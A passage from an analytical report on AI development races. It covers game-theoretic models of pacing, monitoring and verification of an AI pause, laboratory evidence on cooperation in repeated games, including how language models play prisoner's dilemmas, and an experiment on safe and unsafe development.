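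### Delay works like impatience

Suppose Lab B needs *n* years to find out that Lab A is racing and to start racing in reply. If A cheats, it gets T in each of those years and P in every later year, which is worth [(1 − δⁿ)T + δⁿP]/(1 − δ). Cooperating is still worth R/(1 − δ), so it is at least as good if

δⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs in the first table, the threshold is still one half, but it now applies to the discount factor over the whole delay. The next table applies this threshold to the government with an effective yearly discount factor of 0.855.

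| Time the rival needs to notice and respond | Factor over that time | Value of cooperating | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.855 | 20.7 | 10.9 |
| 2 years | 0.73 | 20.7 | 14.3 |
| 4 years | 0.53 | 20.7 | 19.7 |
| 6 years | 0.39 | 20.7 | 23.7 |

Cooperation fails once the delay exceeds about 4.4 years. With a six-year delay, this patient government has as much reason to cheat as one that would be caught within a year but values next year's payoff at only 39% of today's.

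A quick response can also lead a government with a short horizon to cooperate. The government with an effective factor of 0.475 raced when its rival took a year to respond, but it would cooperate if the rival could catch and answer cheating within about eleven months.

Like the grim-trigger condition, this calculation leaves out any lasting lead that A gains by cheating, so it makes cooperation look easier than it is.

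### Progress that rivals cannot see

In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, new capabilities stay hidden until they are deployed after a fixed lag, and they affect profits and risk only from then on. A firm that stops pacing can therefore race unseen for the whole lag. Its rival then races too, but neither can exceed the maximum speed, so the rival never closes the gap.

If the danger is too low for joint pacing to beat joint racing, pacing fails no matter how quickly firms can notice and answer cheating. If the danger is high enough that a firm would slow down even against a rival that always races, pacing survives no matter how long the response takes. Between those cutoffs, pacing survives only if firms can respond within a certain time, provided the danger never rises past the upper cutoff.

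To see how long that is, take the earlier example in which the hazard is 0.9 at any distance above the safety threshold. At a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.4 for each unit of current profit. Cheating with a lag of *L* is worth

(1 − e^(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + e^(−2.4*L*)/2.9.

This rises from 0.345 with no lag towards 0.417 as the lag grows, reaching 0.4 at a lag of 0.61. The table gives the same calculation for other discount rates. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to add one unit of capability, and that gain would multiply its profit by about seven if its rival stood still.

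| Discount rate | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 |

In this example, patience makes no difference when firms see each other's progress immediately, but it matters again when they can hide their progress, because a cheater benefits from its secret lead early and faces most of the danger later.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before they deploy it. One way to do this would be to let an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company.

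### When faster news makes matters worse

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot start again, and in one version each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped falls behind while its rival's racing remains dangerous. If the average delay is long enough, both firms racing forever is an equilibrium, even though each would stop if it knew the other had. In the paper's main example, this happens when the average delay is more than 15 units of time.

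Distrust complicates the effect of speed. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is willing to stop, and that otherwise the rival will race whatever happens. With Fudenberg and Koh's numbers, stopping together is worth 10 per unit of current profit, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping while the rival races forever is worth 0.74.

The firms could agree to stop on a certain date, but each would then be tempted to keep racing until it had proof that the other had stopped. One firm could instead stop first and hope the other follows.

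| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Value of waiting for proof, if the rival stops on the date | Value of stopping first, if the rival is willing to follow | What can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.9 | Firms may stop on the date or race forever |
| 1 | 6.9 | 4.7 | Firms always race forever |
| 0.5 | 8.1 | 6.3 | Stopping first pays |

With a delay of 2.5, a firm that waits for proof gives up 5 if its rival stops on the date, a loss just large enough to make it stop on time. With a delay of 1, it gives up only 3.1. An 8.3% chance of losing 3.1 by waiting is better than a 91.7% chance of losing 0.44 by stopping alone, so both firms wait and neither stops. Once the delay falls below about 0.56, a firm can notice and answer cheating soon enough to risk stopping first.

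Even then, early stopping returns only gradually as the delay shrinks. With a delay of 0.5, Fudenberg and Koh's result guarantees only that two willing firms race forever with a probability of at most 90%. With a delay of 0.1, that limit falls to 39%. An 8.3% chance of a willing rival reflects very deep distrust, and the middle range disappears if trust is high enough. But for two very suspicious rivals, a modest improvement in monitoring could be worse than no improvement.

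### A pause with a clock

So far the delay has been fixed, but in a pause on AI development, the time available to respond may shrink even while both sides comply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning what the leader has discovered. That learning closes about a tenth of the gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows. If the leader halts, the follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

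If both countries pause capability research but keep adding computing power, a secret programme needs less time to catch up the later it starts. Computing power doubles every six months in this scenario, and Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles its speed, so research capacity doubles every year. A programme that starts a year into the pause has the same gap to close but twice the research capacity. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 months after two, but an observer who looked only at the two countries' AI systems would not see this change.

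Gan then asks when both countries would still accept the pause. In his example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1. A secret advance that the rival doesn't answer is worth 3.2, and waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts its programme and both get 1.

A country will comply if the chance of being caught, *p*, satisfies

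2.5 ≥ 1 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*),

which requires *p* to be at least 32%. If inspectors would make *m* findings a month on average, the chance that they find nothing during a response window of *w* months is e^(−*mw*). Deterrence therefore requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*. With a 12-month window, one finding every 31 months is enough.

But monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and restraint is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. If the window is shorter than 6.89 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

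| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, the last date at which the countries can sustain cooperation. If monitoring costs half as much, they can sustain it until month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart before a cheater could catch up, and the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause cannot begin.

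These dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost and says no evidence guides his values for survival and strategic control. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the last date falls from 18.9 to 10.9. He also fixes the leader's own window for cheating at 12 months. If that window shrinks as well, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, the date falls to 12.4.

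Gan's main example also assumes that a country loses its strategic position once its rival overtakes it. In the example's simulation, a leader that failed to notice the cheating for the whole pause would still reach the final milestone first after restarting, because its research is so much faster. The time needed to notice and answer cheating therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example if the cheater could use it to coerce its rival before the race ended.

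The dates would also change if the model accounted for patience. Gan leaves out discounting within the game and notes that including it would raise the monitoring required, because late discovery would hurt a cheater less.

Deterrence also fails if the victim of cheating would be too afraid of a race to respond. In the scenario that Gan uses to set the model's speed, a race that starts at the beginning of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If governments believed that figure, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk from a race is low enough to make the leader's threat to join one believable. At the original monitoring cost, cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4.

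### Acting before the window closes

A leader that expects to have less and less time to notice and answer cheating has a reason to leave the agreement early. Political scientists call this a commitment problem because, as in Tingley's experiment, nothing forces the side that is growing stronger to keep its promises. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) showed how this can lead to war even when both sides know everything about each other.

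Suppose two states share benefits worth 1 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of them. State 1 has a 30% chance of winning a war today and a 70% chance from next year on. If State 2 fights now, it gets an average of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year. If it waits, State 1 could get an average of 0.56 a year by fighting, so State 2 will have to concede at least that much and keep at most 0.44.

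Both states would prefer a permanent split of 0.6 for State 2 and 0.4 for State 1 to a war today. But State 1 would break the deal next year, when it could get more by fighting. The best it can do is let State 2 take everything this year. That is not enough if

0.56/(1 − δ) > 1 + 0.44δ/(1 − δ),

or δ > 0.79. Impatient states take the immediate gain and keep the peace, while patient ones fight. If State 1's chance of winning were going to rise only to 50%, State 2 would keep up to 0.6 a year and would wait however patient it was. Powell accordingly finds that the danger comes from shifts in power that are both large and rapid.

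Powell wrote about war, but a similar shift happens during Gan's pause. The follower becomes more able to break out every month, and it cannot commit to not doing so. Gan solves each review date separately, so his leader never considers quitting early. A leader that looked ahead might restart well before month 18.9, and a follower that expected this would have less reason to comply in the meantime.

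Powell shows that the same problem can arise when states bargain over something that will bring power later, such as the Golan Heights before the 1967 war. Computing power is also a source of later power in an AI agreement, so a pause that lets both sides keep building data centres leaves each with less time to respond to cheating. If the countries froze their computing power as well, the response time in Gan's model would stop shrinking, but they would also give up growth in the commercial services that run on that computing power.

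### Would breakout be too easy?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case against such agreements in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that any deal to hold back superintelligence would be unstable because breakout would be too easy. Each side would know that a lead of a few months might be decisive, and would fear that the other was about to take it.

Gan's results support this claim when the rivals are close. At the start of a pause, a follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research would need 4.4 months to catch up. Deterrence requires 6.89 months, so no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost. If the two countries start level, they can never agree if a six-month lead is decisive, but they can cooperate until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months.

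The claim is weaker if monitoring costs less. At half the monitoring cost, the window only needs to be 3.45 months, so even a follower with equal computing power can be deterred at the start. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching a cheater is enough to deter cheating, but a breakout attempt would then succeed 68% of the time. A government that wanted to prevent a breakout, and not only make it unprofitable, would need more monitoring.

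*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for US companies that show what inspection might involve. Each company would have to devote at least, for example, 70% of its computing power to serving customers and 25% to safety research. Outside auditors with extensive access would check these shares. The companies would also have to publish nearly all the code and results of their safety work, so the auditors would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety. Publication would give companies little reason to disguise secret capability research as safety work, and it would make blatant cheating easy to spot.

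A domestic rule is easier to enforce than a treaty because one government can order every company to admit auditors. Lifland and colleagues think a domestic rule would also slow China, whose companies would have less advanced American models to learn from or steal. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the leader's discoveries reach the follower lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months.

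A faster response helps too. In the example that ends at month 18.9, the leader restarts its programme as soon as it discovers cheating. If restarting takes one month, the last date falls to month 14.8, and if it takes two, to month 10.9. Keeping staff and plans ready for a restart would therefore make a pause last longer, although a rival might mistake such preparations for cheating.

The countries could also agree to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it. Gan estimates that this would cut the remaining risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third. In his example, that cut raises the value of restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. Cooperation then lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. The gain remains as long as checking the safety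 work raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27%.

These replies show that breakout is not always too easy, but they depend on conditions that a close race might not meet. Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest where the rivals are nearly equal and a short lead would be decisive. In that case, an agreement needs cheap, fast inspection in place before it starts.

### The cost of being watched

Gan's monitoring cost includes only resources. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring often does more harm by weakening the inspected state's security. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A workable agreement has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival gains a military advantage. In some cases, no level of inspection meets both conditions.

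Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, and this failure contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which each side could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

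These cases suggest that a state may refuse inspections for reasons other than a plan to cheat. A rival that takes the refusal as proof of cheating could end a pause that both sides were keeping.

The trade-off could be severe for AI. Inspectors who check that a data centre is not training a more capable model might learn how its owner builds models or where the site is vulnerable to sabotage. In Gan's model, the follower initially gets about four fifths of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If inspections leaked more of those discoveries, they would reduce the time available to respond to cheating, when they were meant to protect it.

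Some inspections reveal less than others. Auditors who only measure how a data centre divides its computing power need not read its code, and publishing safety research shares work that each side would want the other to use. Coe and Vaynman found that the superpowers accepted inspections in the rare cases where they thought the risk of exposure was mild. Gan leaves open the technical question of whether such limited checks could reliably reveal a secret AI programme.

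## Do people cooperate more when they expect to meet again?

Laboratory experiments let economists change how long a rivalry lasts while keeping everything else the same. In most of them, pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma for money, and a random draw after each round determines whether the pair plays again. Nobody knows which round will be the last, so a student who defects (the laboratory equivalent of racing) always risks retaliation.

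Early results were mixed. Roth and Murnighan (1978) raised the chance of another round from about 10% to about 90%, and the share of students who cooperated in the first round rose from 19% to 36%. In their 1983 study, cooperation was highest when the chance was 50%. But the students in both studies played against a programmed opponent, and their pay was not proportional to their points.

### Random endings and fixed endings

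In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play against each other. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game went on. The chance of another round was zero, one half or three quarters, so the games lasted one, two or four rounds on average. In the other sessions, games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, and the students knew this.

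The fixed-length games test whether people cooperate more in longer games for reasons unrelated to future punishment. If they do, two games of the same expected length should produce the same amount of cooperation, whether they end after a set number of rounds or at random.

| Length in rounds (average length if the ending is random) | First round, random ending | First round, fixed ending | Last round, fixed ending | Same round, random ending |
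|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 7% | 26% |
| 4 | 46% | 35% | 11% | 35% |

These figures exclude each student's first three games of each kind, when they were still learning. Students cooperated more when the ending was random, and the gap widened as the fixed games neared their end. In the fourth and last round of a fixed game, students cooperated about as rarely as in a game with only one round.

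Dal Bó also tested whether the grim-trigger threshold mattered. With a one-half chance of another round, he compared two sets of payoffs, one with a threshold of about 0.54 and the other about 0.45. Both students cooperated in 3% of rounds with the higher threshold and 19% with the lower one. The theory correctly predicted which payoffs would produce more cooperation, but pairs usually failed to cooperate even when the threshold was low enough to allow it.

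Other researchers have not always found that random endings increase cooperation. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which groups contributed no more to a shared fund when the ending was random. It also cites a prisoner's dilemma experiment that found no difference, but the participants played only one repeated game, so they had no chance to learn.

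### When cooperation is possible but rare

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) studied how people play with practice. They had 266 New York University students each play between 23 and 77 repeated games, changing partners at random between games. In each round, a student earned 50 points for defecting against a cooperator, 12 for cooperating against a defector and 25 if both defected. They varied the payoff for mutual cooperation and the chance of another round. The next table gives the share of students who cooperated in the first round of a game, and how confident a student must be that the partner will play grim trigger instead of always defecting for cooperating to be worthwhile.

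| Chance of another round | Payoff for mutual cooperation | Grim-trigger threshold | Confidence needed | Cooperated, first game | Cooperated, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.72 | Never enough | 34% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.08 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.72 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.08 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

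Five of the six settings pass the grim-trigger test, but cooperation in them ranged from 19% to 85%. The cooperation rate is predicted much better by how confident a player must be in the other's cooperation for cooperating to be worthwhile. A higher chance of another round made little difference to cooperation in the first game but a large difference over the whole session.

Cooperation rates in the different settings diverged as students gained experience. Where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, the share of students who opened by cooperating fell from 29% at the start to about 6% after more than a hundred rounds. Where it was an equilibrium but required a student to be more than 50% confident that the partner would cooperate, the share fell from 31% to 22%. Where less than 50% confidence was enough, it rose from 47% to 71%, although three of the nine sessions in those settings ended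 with less cooperation than they began with.

The survey pools data from 15 papers covering 2,415 participants and more than 157,000 choices. By their seventh game, 49% of participants cooperated in the first round when cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14% when it could not. The share was 56% when cooperation was also risk-dominant.

Four of the pooled settings isolate the effect of the exploited payoff. All four had a three-quarters chance of another round and a grim-trigger threshold of one half. The next table puts their payoffs on the same scale as the report's first payoff table, with 5 for temptation, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

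| Exploited payoff | Confidence needed | Cooperated in the first round of the seventh game | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 59% | 56 |
| 0 | 20% | 54% | 114 |
| −1 | 33% | 40% | 42 |
| −15 | 80% | 0% | 20 |

The groups are small and come from different laboratories, so the exact percentages mean little. But cooperation falls steadily as being exploited becomes worse, which is what the risk-dominance threshold predicts.

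People can cooperate despite unfavourable payoffs, but only if they expect a rivalry to last a very long time. Later experiments raised the chance of another round in the least generous of the 2011 games, where mutual cooperation pays 32. With a 90% chance, 30% of students cooperated in the first round of their seventh game. With a 95% chance, when a game lasts 20 rounds on average, 60% did.

Students mostly had an accurate idea of how long games would last. When Dal Bó asked them to guess, their average answers were 1.96 rounds for games that lasted two on average and 3.81 for games that lasted four. But chance events still affected whether they cooperated. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that a student whose last game happened to run for 15 rounds instead of 5 was about six percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next, although the partner was usually new and the odds of the game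 continuing had not changed. A student whose last partner had opened by cooperating was 12 points more likely to cooperate. Early luck can therefore lead two groups facing the same odds to develop different habits of cooperation.

Participants' choices also show that they used the threat of future defection to encourage cooperation. In most settings, three simple strategies account for most of their choices: always defecting, grim trigger and tit for tat. Very few people cooperated unconditionally.

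### When everyone knows the last round

Backward induction predicts that people who know which round is last will not cooperate in any round. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, investigated why earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether people learn to behave this way. They reanalysed five of those experiments, with 340 participants. As people gained experience, average cooperation rose in games of more than eight rounds and fell in games of fewer than eight.

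In their own experiment, students played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made cooperation either easy or difficult. In the easy eight-round game, the share who cooperated in the first round climbed to nearly 90%, while cooperation in the last round declined throughout the session. Cooperation in the seventh round rose briefly before declining, and in the sixth it rose for longer before declining. In the students' early eight-round games, the cooperation rate dropped sharply after about round six. By the end of the session, the drop came after round four or five.

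Embrey and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of learning with opposite effects on cooperation. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, they settle on cooperating until a chosen round, or until their partner defects, and defecting from then on. This reduces early defections, so average cooperation can rise. But the best reply to a partner who will stop cooperating in round seven is to stop in round six, so people gradually choose earlier stopping points. Researchers who used long games and ended their experiments early saw mostly the first effect, while those who used short games saw mostly the second.

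Cooperation unravels slowly. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation was still not falling after 30 games. When Embrey and colleagues simulated much longer play with a model of how each student learned, cooperation kept declining but stayed well above zero where the payoffs were favourable.

They also tested the common explanation that people cooperate more in longer games because it is hard to reason backwards through many rounds. The difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game required the same confidence in a partner, so if this explanation were right, the eight-round game should have produced more cooperation. Instead, between 40% and 60% of students opened by cooperating in most games of both kinds, with no reliable difference. Longer games seem to increase cooperation because they offer more rounds of mutual benefit for the same risk of being exploited once.

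Two firms that know when their rivalry will end are likely to be like beginners in the experiments, because they will not run the same race 30 times. The experiments suggest that such firms could cooperate for most of the race and defect near the end.

### The patience that people bring with them

In all of these experiments, the experimenter changes the horizon, so the results don't show how patient the players are. Somebody who discounts the future by 30% a year values a payment due in an hour at only about 0.003% less than one due now. Dal Bó therefore ignored the students' own time preferences, since he paid them at the end of the session and very little time passed between rounds.

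Some researchers simulate impatience by shrinking the payoffs after each round. Feinberg and Husted (1993) found that students cooperated slightly more when payoffs shrank more slowly, though the sums were low. Fréchette and Yuksel (2014) compared several ways of creating a time horizon, using one game where cooperation could be an equilibrium and another where it could not. Students cooperated more in the first game with every method. The difference between the games was largest with a simple random ending and smallest when payoffs shrank over some guaranteed rounds before random endings began.

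Davis and colleagues (2016) measured people's patience, then watched them play repeated games, and found no correlation between patience and cooperation. This is the only study of measured patience that Dal Bó and Fréchette cite, and its result is what the theory would predict for a game that lasts an hour. The result is evidence against the idea that patient people are more cooperative in general, perhaps because they plan ahead or control their temper. It is not evidence that patience is unimportant when the benefits of cooperating arrive over decades. Testing that would require paying people for different rounds weeks or months apart, so that impatience could affect their choices.

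Other personal traits have also proved poor predictors of cooperation. Proto and colleagues (2014) split people into two groups by intelligence test score. When the chance of another round was high, both groups behaved alike in the first game, but the higher-scoring group learned to cooperate as the session went on. When the chance was lower, the researchers found no such difference, and personality traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness had no systematic effect. Three of the four studies of risk aversion found no link with cooperation, and the fourth found that risk-averse people cooperated less. People who gave more money to strangers in a separate game cooperated more only where cooperation could not be an equilibrium.

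Most people seem to cooperate because they expect to benefit. Reuben and Suetens (2012) let players submit one choice in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. Players cooperated more when the game might continue. Even when they knew that the other player was cooperating in the last round, few cooperated in return. The same person can therefore cooperate or defect depending on whether the game might continue, which may be why traits explain so little about who cooperates.

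### Language models as players

People have begun to let AI systems negotiate and buy things for them, and researchers have started testing large language models in repeated games. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI and Google in tournaments against ten programmed strategies, such as tit for tat and grim trigger. The tournaments used the payoffs in this report's first payoff table, and the researchers told the models the chance that each round would be the last. Cooperation could be an equilibrium when that chance was 10% or 25%, but not when it was 75%.

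| Model | Cooperation, 10% chance of ending | Cooperation, 25% | Cooperation, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 81% | 80% | Not run |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 63% | 47% | Not run |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 88% | 87% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 85% | 77% | 2% |

Google's models cooperated less when they could expect fewer future rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating when the chance of the game ending reached 75%. OpenAI's models barely adjusted. After each phase, strategies that had scored well gained copies and weak ones lost them. In the 75% tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini disappeared by the third phase.

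GPT-4o mini's 96% cooperation rate in that tournament comes mostly from its cooperative opening moves. It never defected first, and most matches ended after one round, which left little time to retaliate. In the other tournaments it usually retaliated after a rival exploited it, so the 96% does not mean that it became more trusting. The researchers also ran each tournament only once, and a model's cooperation rate depends on which opponents survive.

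The models gave a short written reason for every move. In the sample the researchers analysed, Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned the horizon in 146 of 148 explanations in the 75% tournament, and GPT-4o mini did so in only 3 of 10. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that this reasoning drives the models' decisions. The correlation is suggestive, but a model's stated reason may not have produced its move.

Known endings divide the models too. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers, including in ten-round games whose length the models knew. Three kinds of behaviour stood out:

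- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and still did so 56% to 57% of the time in the last.
- Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth.
- OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

Human players usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round, so Claude cooperated far more than people do and Gemini 3 Pro less. Affonso suggests that cooperation may work as a value in itself for the Claude models, but acknowledges that they may just tend not to reason backwards from the last round.

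In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) found that older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large) also defected more as the known end of a ten-round game approached. Playing in Vietnamese instead of English sometimes changed a model's behaviour as much as replacing it with another model.

Newer models have replaced all of those tested in the two 2025 studies and several of those in Affonso's, and the old cooperation rates are a poor guide to the new models. In Affonso's tests, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 50% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while it rose from 8% to 57% over a few generations of Google's Flash models. GPT-5.4, a larger OpenAI model, cooperated 48% of the time. If a firm or government relied on such a system for strategic advice, an upgrade could change how the system weighs the future.

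### From students to firms and states

In experiments, people who have experience with the game cooperate more when it is more likely to continue, and this finding holds across many laboratories and payoffs. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over to firms and states than the percentages are. Dal Bó and Fréchette advise paying more attention to comparisons between settings than to exact thresholds, because participants may not fully believe the stated odds of another round.

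However, the chance of meeting again affects people's choices more once they have experience with the game. For one typical set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to about 90% increases the share of people who cooperate in the opening round by 14 percentage points in the first game, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth. Governments cannot practise a race for a decisive technology 15 times with different rivals. They may learn from decades of dealing with each other over trade or weapons, but if a new race is more like a first game, the length of the rivalry could matter much less than the main results suggest.

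The stakes are also tiny. A student in Dal Bó's experiment who exploited a cooperator gained 12.5 or 17.5 cents in that round, and the average student went home with about $19. Larger stakes might make people think harder about the future. They might also make people more afraid of being exploited, and the experiments suggest that this fear reduces cooperation sharply. A government that thinks losing a race would threaten its survival may be more like the 20 students whose payoff for being exploited was −15 than like the other groups. None of those 20 cooperated in the first round of their seventh game.

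Students in these experiments know the exact odds of another round, have equal strength and usually see what their partner did. Often none of this is true of rivals in a technology race. Imperfect information does not always prevent cooperation in the laboratory. Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) reversed one in eight choices at random, and people cooperated at least about as much as Dal Bó and Fréchette would expect without the errors. In Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), players saw only a noisy signal of each other's choices, and they cooperated less as the noise increased. In both experiments the players knew how unreliable their information was, but a government may not know how much it is missing.

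The experiments differ most from a technology race in that the students face the same payoffs every round, while rivals in a race can build a lasting lead or win a prize that ends the contest. This difference underlies Fearon's objection to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and it makes the experiments much weaker evidence about a race that somebody expects to win than about rivals who expect to keep facing the same choice.

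## What do people do in experimental technology races?

In race experiments, unlike the repeated games, players can build a lead and win a prize for finishing first.

### Choosing between Safe and Unsafe

Fernández Domingos and Han turned the theoretical race between safe and unsafe teams into a game for human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited players online, paired them and asked each to run a company competing for "technological supremacy". Each round, players choose Safe development, which moves their company one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moves it one and a half steps. The race lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players get 50 each.

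Each round also pays the same small sums as a round of the theoretical race, so choosing Unsafe always earns a player more in that round.

As in the theoretical race, choosing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything a player had earned. Only players who won or tied faced this risk, which rose in proportion to their share of Unsafe choices. For a player who always chose Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

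The next table gives average earnings for players who make the same choice in every round.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against a Safe rival | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe against an Unsafe rival | 61 | 27 | 7 |

When the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the choice between always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe is a stag hunt. But players can also choose Unsafe just often enough to win. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, a player who chooses Unsafe once against a Safe rival takes the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback. That is worth about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying level with the rival.

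Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected players' appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players in both the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

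They then added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but they recruited this group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that control for nationality and other traits, the difference is no longer significant.

### Copying the rival and falling behind

In 2,888 decisions by 338 players, Fernández Domingos and Han also found that a rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next one. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that the player would do the same were about 2.3 times as high, enough to turn a 50% chance into 70%. Part of this link may reflect pairs in which both players favoured Unsafe from the start. In a model that allows for such differences between pairs, the link for players who had just chosen Safe themselves is less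 than half as strong and narrowly misses statistical significance.

Players who matched an Unsafe rival were not necessarily retaliating. Matching mainly stops the gap between them from growing. It does not punish the rival as defection does in a prisoner's dilemma, because two Unsafe players earn more per round than two Safe ones.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe, but this result is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated association reverses, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance, and they warn against treating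 the associations as causal.

To interpret the results, the researchers built a model with four strategies. One always plays Safe and one always plays Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. The simulated players imitate higher earners, like the teams in the theoretical race, and sometimes switch strategies at random.

When imitation is strong, the always-Unsafe strategy takes over at a maximum risk of 10%, the copier that starts with Unsafe at 60%, and the copier that starts with Safe at 90%. The always-Safe strategy never survives, because a copier that starts with Unsafe stays half a step ahead of it and wins the prize.

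The Safe-starting copier succeeds at 90% because it loses the prize to an always-Unsafe rival and so never risks a setback. It trails that rival by half a step throughout and earns 16.6 points on average, while the winner earns 11.8. This result depends on the rule that only winners suffer setbacks, which would not hold for an AI accident that harmed the loser too.

The strong-imitation version also predicts almost no Unsafe play at 90%, where real players chose Unsafe more than half the time. The model fits the data best when imitation is so weak that a player copies someone who earns 50 points more only 62% of the time, compared with 50% if players ignored earnings. The model therefore fits largely because it allows for a lot of noise, so its fit is weak evidence that people used these four strategies.

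### Do leaders press on and laggards give up?

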